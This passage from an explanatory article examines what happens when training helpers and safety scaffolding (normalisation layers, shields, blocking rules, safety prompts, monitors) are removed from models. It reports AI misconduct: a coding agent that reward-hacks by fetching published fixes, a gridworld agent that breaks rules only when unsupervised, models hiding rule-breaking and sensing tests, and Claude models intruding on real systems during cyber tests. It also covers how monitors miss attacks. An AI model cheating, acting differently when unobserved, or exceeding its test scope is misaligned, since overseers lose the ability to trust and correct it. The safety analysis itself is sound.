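Li and colleagues also tested larger models on logic puzzles that take three to ten steps. They replaced the written steps with latent tokens, internal vectors that need not correspond to words. Qwen3-4B solved 100% of the puzzles with written steps and 77.9% with ordinary latent tokens. When training also pulled each latent token towards the model's own representation of the step it replaced, accuracy rose to 95.0%. Both versions with latent tokens were about 54 times as fast as written reasoning.

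This method removes the written step from the model's input but still uses it in the learning signal. Bai and colleagues' running totals and the hidden tool output in Cui and colleagues' Tool-to-Self play a similar role. Withdrawing a helper from the input first, and from the learning signal only later, therefore seems a promising way to preserve what it did.

Current methods still have limits. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports that adding latent tokens improves accuracy at first, but that training then becomes unstable and sometimes collapses. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, partly because they learn shortcuts, models that reason internally are often less accurate than those that write out their steps. Even when the model stays as accurate, internal reasoning leaves no text for a person to check.

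### Removing a part and retraining briefly

Some helpers matter mainly while a model is learning. Normalisation layers, for example, stabilise training and keep the signals inside a language model at a steady size. For each token, they subtract the average of its internal numbers and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) showed that a finished model can be fine-tuned to work without these layers.

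Heimersheim replaced the standard deviation, which the model normally recalculates for every token, with a fixed average. Doing this in all layers at once permanently broke GPT-2 Small, whose loss, normally about 3, stayed above 20 or became impossible to calculate. Changing one layer at a time, with a little training in between, sometimes raised the loss to about 20, but the model recovered. The whole process used about 500 million tokens, a small fraction of the original training data, and took two hours on one graphics processor.

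The model without normalisation had a final loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. On a broader collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of this size is roughly equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million weights, so normalisation still makes a small but useful contribution.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). The earlier procedure did not work on the larger models, so they added a training penalty that kept the internal signals of different tokens at similar sizes. The table shows the loss on web text similar to the retraining data.

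| Model | Retraining steps | With normalisation | Without it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer retraining did not close the gap. The models without normalisation were also overconfident, giving too much probability to their preferred next token.

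The XL model did much worse on text outside its retraining data. On a broader collection, its average loss was 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The median losses were similar because a handful of texts caused nearly all of the increase. When Baroni and colleagues excluded texts with tokens that never occurred in the retraining data, such as certain control characters, the gap in average loss shrank to 0.025. The original model had relied on normalisation to handle these unusual inputs, and the retraining data contained no examples from which the model could learn to handle them without it.

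A developer can also fade out normalisation during the original training. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, used a gate g that falls smoothly from 1 to 0. Leaving out some learned scaling factors, each layer's output is

g × normalised signal + (1 − g) × c × original signal

The constant c makes the two terms as similar as possible when the fading begins. This allowed Kanavalau and colleagues to fade all the chosen layers together, whereas Heimersheim's abrupt replacement had to be done layer by layer. In models with 1 to 30 million weights, trained on simple stories, the final loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than with normalisation.

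Those models kept the last normalisation layer, which also limited the size of their outputs. When that layer was removed too, the models could lower their loss by making their outputs ever larger, and therefore more confident, instead of improving their predictions. Removing the layer therefore required another way to limit output size, and a penalty on the size of the final signal largely prevented the problem.

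DroPE, a method published in December 2025, applies the same sequence to position signals, which indicate where each token stands in a text. It removes them after pretraining and then briefly retrains the model to recalibrate it. This can plausibly work because a model that reads from left to right has another source of information about order, since later tokens can draw on more of the text than earlier ones.

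### Leaving the helper out at random

Another option is to leave the helper out of some training steps from the beginning, much as dropout does with the units of a network. Deng and colleagues did a little of this by deleting more of the working than their schedule required in about 2% of cases, which gave the model some practice at the next stage. Without these extra deletions, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication fell to zero after about 50 tokens had been deleted, and never fully recovered. Cheng and colleagues similarly mixed tool and text-only demonstrations, which greatly reduced dependence on a code interpreter.

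Random omission and gradual withdrawal differ mainly in when the model practices without the helper. With a constant rate of omission, much of that practice comes early in training, when the model is least able to benefit. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an untrained agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, so early attempts without the shield would have taught it little about succeeding.

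When the helper is a safety filter, or shield, practicing without it early in training also leads to more safety violations. Carr and colleagues' unshielded agents committed a violation in 63% of training episodes. At that rate, leaving the shield out of a random tenth of 5,000 episodes would cause about 315 violations, compared with 27 under gradual withdrawal. This estimate is rough because practice with the shield would change how quickly the agent improved.

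Random omission seems better suited to a helper that will stay in use but may occasionally be unavailable, such as a search engine, because the model continues to be trained both with and without it. By the end of a gradual withdrawal, the model is trained only without the helper. None of these experiments compares the two schedules for the same helper.

### Why safety filters are harder to fade out

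No schedule for withdrawing a helper works if the model cannot do the helper's job. GPT-2 Small could not internalise 11-digit multiplication, and no amount of retraining fully replaced normalisation. Missing information is an even firmer limit. Carr and colleagues' agents kept receiving the list of possible states after the shield was removed. Without that list, the trained agents would have lacked an input they needed to act.

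Training also has to expose the model to the consequences of its own mistakes, which does little harm for most helpers. When a language model's loss jumps to 20 for a few steps, the developer loses some computing time, but a robot that makes a mistake without its safety filter may hit somebody.

Suppose the filter is on with probability p in each episode, and the agent would cause an accident with probability u if the filter were off. The chance of an accident is then

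(1 − p) × u

Without another source of information, the agent learns about these dangers only from accidents, so fewer accidents mean fewer lessons. Gradual withdrawal limits accidents by lowering p only as u falls. If u is 0.4, switching the filter off at once causes accidents in 40% of episodes, while reducing p to 0.95 causes them in 2%. Once u has fallen to 0.04, p can drop to 0.5 at the same accident rate. A fixed timetable may withdraw help faster than the agent learns, so Zhang and colleagues' algorithm reduces the supervisor's share only after the blended policy reaches a target score. Their experiments, however, used a timetable.

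Rare dangers are especially hard to learn from and to test for. If a danger arises once in 1,000 episodes and the filter is off half the time, 4,000 episodes of withdrawal provide about two chances to learn from it. In testing, if an agent has no accidents in N independent unfiltered episodes, its accident rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without an accident.

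Developers can avoid some of this harm by having the agent practise in simulation, if the simulator includes the relevant dangers. They can also teach the agent about unsafe actions while the filter still blocks them, either by penalising the agent when the filter corrects it or by distilling the filter into the policy. Carr and colleagues see removal as most relevant when a shield is too cautious and a violation would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical". When they removed the shield gradually, there were still five violations, compared with none for the agents that kept it.

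## What the evidence says about removing safety scaffolding from language models

Safety scaffolding is the set of protections that companies put around a language model, such as rules in the prompt, limits on the commands an agent can run, filters on its answers and a second model that reviews its actions. Removing a layer always removes the protection it gave. The layer's role in training, if it had one, determines whether the model has also come to depend on it.

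### Where scaffolding enters training

| When the layer arrives | Examples | What its removal does |
|---|---|---|
| After training | A classifier that screens answers; a monitor that reviews an agent's actions | The system loses a check, but the model's weights are what they would have been anyway |
| During RL, as a limit on actions | A sandbox, meaning a sealed-off computer environment; blocked commands | The model gains options whose results it has never experienced |
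| During training, as text | A system prompt; a written safety specification; a chat template, the fixed markers and wording around a user's message | The model loses a cue that its behaviour may be tied to |

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes scaffolding that developers can add after training. The company monitors its internal use of its models first with probes that read a model's internal signals, then with a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. Switching this system off would not change the model itself. A monitor that took no part in training therefore has no dependence cost, but it can still have a large removal drop, because the harm it prevented would return.

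The same component can fall into different categories. A monitor becomes a training helper once a developer rewards the model for satisfying it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxing both in training and in the company's own use of its models.

### A coding model trained behind a blocking rule

Qwen3-Coder-Next, the coding model described earlier, got part of its training from an agent that was itself trained with a filter in place. The agent had to repair bugs in real software projects from GitHub. Each project's later history contains the true repair, which the agent could copy to collect the reward. Qwen Team removed the obvious routes to that history, but as training went on, the agent found others, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading a fresh copy. Cutting off the network was impractical because the agent needed it to install packages and read documentation.

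Qwen Team therefore added a rule that blocked any tool call containing both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget". The agent then received a message that the action was prohibited. After inspecting the agent's runs by hand, Qwen Team reported that the rule "effectively eliminated" the cheating. In training without the rule, the agent learned to extract the answers with various git commands as it became more capable.

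These observations cover one agent trained and observed with the rule, and another trained and observed without it. Qwen Team did not test what the first agent does when the rule is removed. It may have learned to leave the published fix alone. But it may have learned only that such calls fail, or it may still try one occasionally, and in either case some of its attempts would start to succeed without the rule.

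The learning signal doesn't settle which is more likely. Unlike an action mask, the rule blocks a forbidden call only after the agent has written it, which uses up a turn. That gives the agent some reason to stop trying. But the penalties Qwen Team describes are for malformed calls and runs that exceed the turn limit. If a run contains a blocked call and still ends in a correct repair, a reward for the whole run makes the blocked call slightly more likely too.

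Qwen Team trained this agent as one of several specialist models, then distilled them into the single model it released. That model's weights are public, so anyone can run it without the rule.

### Why a filter that rarely acts may still be needed

A developer who wants to drop a filter will probably look at how often it acts. Suppose it blocks 1% of an agent's steps, and that blocks are independent of each other. In a task of 100 steps, the chance of at least one block is

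1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

The filter blocks only 1% of steps but changes 63% of the tasks. In a task of 1,000 steps, it is almost certain to block at least one step.

The share of tasks affected depends on whether blocks occur independently. If they come in bursts of ten because the agent keeps retrying a forbidden command, the same 1% of steps would affect only about 10% of tasks. So the developer needs to count affected tasks as well as blocked steps. Neither count measures harm, since a blocked command might have printed a harmless file or deleted a customer's records.

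A deeper problem with the log is that the filter helped produce it. After a block, the agent reads the refusal and does something else. Without the filter, the forbidden step goes through, and the agent makes its next decision in a situation that the log does not contain. Reassuring figures can also mislead. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone had equal tracking scores with and without its filter, but those scores did not reflect safety violations.

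### The absent supervisor

A safeguard can continue to determine what an agent does even after it stops acting. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small example called the absent supervisor. An agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. A short route leads over a forbidden tile. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only when a supervisor is present, which happens in a random half of the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present.

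The agent is meant to take the long way round every time. Leike and colleagues trained two standard RL algorithms, and both learned to take the short route over the tile whenever the supervisor was absent. Such an agent is almost never punished, because it avoids the tile whenever punishment is possible. The low number of penalties late in training would suggest that the supervisor was no longer needed, but if it were permanently removed, the agent would cross the tile in every episode.

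Könighofer and colleagues' snakes crashed more often without their shield because they had learned less about avoiding collisions. The agent on the grid, by contrast, has learned the safe route but takes it only when the reward favours it. Gradual withdrawal worked for Carr and colleagues because removing the shield exposed their agents to the penalties it had been preventing. Removing the grid agent's supervisor removes the penalty itself, so more practice without the supervisor would reinforce the short route and make matters worse.

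One remedy that Leike and colleagues suggest is random inspection that the agent cannot detect. If the supervisor is present with probability p and the long route costs d extra steps, an agent that cannot tell the difference should go the long way whenever

30 × p > d

For a hypothetical six-step detour, inspecting a little over 20% of episodes would be enough. Another suggestion is to penalise the agent in proportion to the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence. This mutual information is zero if the agent behaves the same way whether or not the supervisor is present.

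The grid demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often language models behave this way. Leike and colleagues also gave the agent a clear signal of the supervisor's presence. A language model would have to infer that presence, but prompts, tool names and file contents offer plenty of clues, so undetectable inspection is harder to arrange than the inequality suggests.

### Safety prompts that fine-tuning wears out

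In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested all four combinations of training and testing a model with and without text scaffolding. They started with Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-weight model already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on school mathematics. In some runs, every training problem came with a recommended safety prompt telling the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. They then sent the model 400 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests whose answers received a judge model's worst rating, averaged over three seeds for the fine-tuned models.

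| Fine-tuning on mathematics | Tested with the safety prompt | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 2.75% |
| With the safety prompt | 18.08% | 6.83% |
| Without the safety prompt | 1.08% | 11.00% |

The scores here count requests that did not draw an unsafe answer, so higher is safer. The model trained with the safety prompt scores 81.92 with the prompt and 93.17 without it. The removal drop is therefore −11.25 points, meaning that removing the prompt made this model safer. The model trained without the prompt scores 89.00 when tested without it, which gives a dependence cost of −4.17 points. By both measures, training with the safety prompt did no harm.

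Yet the model that was trained and run with the safety prompt was the most dangerous. When both fine-tuned models had the prompt, the figure was 18.08% for the one trained with it and 1.08% for the one trained without it. Only this comparison shows the damage, and neither formula makes it. The prompt had stopped working, and the model had not come to depend on it. Before fine-tuning, the prompt was a strong cue for caution. Fine-tuning then placed it in front of thousands of mathematics problems, all of which the model answered, and this probably weakened the cue.

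Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards. This lowers accuracy slightly, with 30.0% of mathematics problems correct compared with 33.5% for the model that used the prompt throughout. A mismatch between training and use does not protect the model by itself. When the model was trained in a plain chat format and then run in another format that also lacked a safety prompt, harmful answers rose to 20.50%. Training with a different safety text, which repeats its reminder after the user's message, left the rate at 10.08% when the standard safety prompt replaced it. The protection seems to come from a safety prompt that fine-tuning has not affected, even indirectly.

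Adding examples of refusals to the training data brought harmful answers close to zero for requests in a style similar to the examples. But when Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that mixed school mathematics with something harmful, the fine-tuned model still answered many of them. Keeping the safety prompt out of training reduced that failure considerably.

These are old, small models, but the template still matters in more recent work. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that distillation on harmless tasks erodes safety faster and further when training uses the chat template. The erosion grows with exposure to the template, persists when the test uses other formats, and comes with larger changes in the internal signals associated with refusing. This suggests the erosion is more than a habit tied to one template. The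 paper's practical advice is similar to that of Lyu and colleagues, who recommend training without the chat template and then using the model with it.

### Rules moved from the prompt into the weights

Text can also be scaffolding that the developer means to remove. In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains a model to apply a written safety specification that it will not see in use:

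1. A model receives a request together with the relevant parts of the specification, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the specification, discards poor examples.
3. The developer deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains.
4. In a later stage of RL, a judge that can read the specification rewards answers that comply with it.

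The specification is privileged information that stays the same for every request, so the student can in principle learn all of it, like the base-9 rule in Zuin and colleagues' experiment. But applying a long document to an unfamiliar request is harder than following one fixed rule, and success on familiar requests does not show that the student has learned the whole document.

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, used deliberative alignment, a method that trains models to reason about written rules before acting, to discourage covert actions such as hiding a broken rule from the user. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion reduced covert actions.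 Some of the improvement may therefore depend on signs of testing that would be missing in ordinary use.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Evaluators sometimes remove safeguards because a filter that blocks dangerous work would hide what a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally released models were off, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

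The figure is alarming, but it measures only how often the model overstepped with the safeguards off, not how often it would have with them on. If the safeguards weren't part of training, the figure also can't be evidence that the model came to depend on them. The simpler reading is that the model already had these tendencies and the safeguards would have stopped some of their effects.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other incidents, all accidental, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The testers knew that the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests, but did not know that the sandbox was also failing to contain them.

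A first scan of about 141,000 records found three of the four incidents but missed a set of records that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better containment would have prevented the damage without correcting either fault.

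### What METR's low-risk judgement rested on

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, as low. It argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have a strong ability to undermine oversight unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about.

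Part of that second argument is that a misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. As with the rarely acting filter, if a monitor catches only 5% of attempts, independently, the probability that it catches at least one of 60 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But a monitor that always misses a particular kind of action will miss it however many times the model tries, and some harm needs only one attempt.

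Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an evaluation organisation. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had argued, mainly because of the limits of what the models can do and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

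The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change during its checks.

METR's earlier reviews relied on similar reasons. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that two older Claude models posed very little risk, partly because their capabilities were limited. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed again, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

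Neither weeks of safe use nor limited capability justifies removing any scaffolding. Weeks of safe use are evidence about the model together with its safeguards, and limited capability is reassuring only until the next model. If safeguards and alignment training contributed little to the case for safety in October 2026, developers will need better evidence about both as capability grows. That evidence has to distinguish what the model does from what its scaffolding prevents.

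### Keeping safeguards or training for their absence

One reason to keep safeguards permanently is that nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more than ever because alignment is not solved. A developer who never removes a filter doesn't need to know whether the model would be safe without it. Engineers can also inspect and repair filters separately from the model.

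This position assumes that the safeguards will be present and will work. The Claude incidents show that they are not always present, and a company that publishes its model's weights gives up all control over whether they are. AISI's own tests cast some doubt on whether the safeguards will work, since the tests indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

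Training a model to be safe without scaffolding would protect people in all of these situations, but it is hard to verify that the training has worked. The model may learn to behave well only in contexts that resemble training or testing. Inoculated traits, for example, can return under prompts related to the inoculation prompt. A developer who believes the training worked may also remove a safeguard that was still preventing rare disasters.

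A model trained to act safely alone can still run behind a filter, and most of the evidence favours doing both. But the evidence does not support a single rule on whether to train a model with the scaffolding it will later have. Wu and colleagues' robots played better because they had adapted to their filter during training, whereas Lyu and colleagues' language model was safest when trained without the safety prompt it later ran with.

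### A removal test for a language model

A four-cell comparison would answer much of what Qwen Team's experiment leaves open. An experimenter could train two copies of the pre-RL model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, one with the blocking rule and one without it, then test both on new tasks with the rule on and off.

The control trains without the rule, so it earns reward for cheating and learns to cheat, which makes the model trained with the rule look good by comparison. A third copy should also train without the rule but lose reward for copying a published repair. The results in the table are invented.

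| Invented share of runs without cheating | Rule on | Rule off |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the rule | 100% | 80% |
| Trained without it | 100% | 30% |
| Trained without it, cheating penalised | 100% | 95% |

The removal drop is 20 points. The dependence cost is −50 points against the plain control and +15 against the penalised one. The two dependence figures would help a developer decide how to train the next model. The decision about whether to remove the rule from this model should depend on how often it cheats without the rule, which is in 20% of runs, and no comparison with another model makes that rate acceptable.

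The experimenter also has to decide how to remove the rule. If the prompt still forbids certain calls, the model may not try them, and the test will measure obedience to the prompt. If the prompt states that the rule is off, the model may treat this as permission. Removing the rule silently comes closest to a failure in real use. Running all three versions would show how much the model's behaviour depends on what it is told about its supervision.

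Distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs per cell at the usual standards of statistical reliability, plus several training seeds. The runs should use a sealed simulation of the internet, because a removal test deliberately creates the conditions under which Mythos 5 affected real organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

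Finally, testing layers one at a time can make each look unnecessary. Two filters may catch the same dangerous command, so removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the command through. Backup components inside GPT-2 similarly hide the importance of the components they replace. Five layers can be turned on and off in 32 combinations. A developer who cannot test them all should at least test turning off, at the same time, layers that could fail together, such as two monitors that run on the same model.
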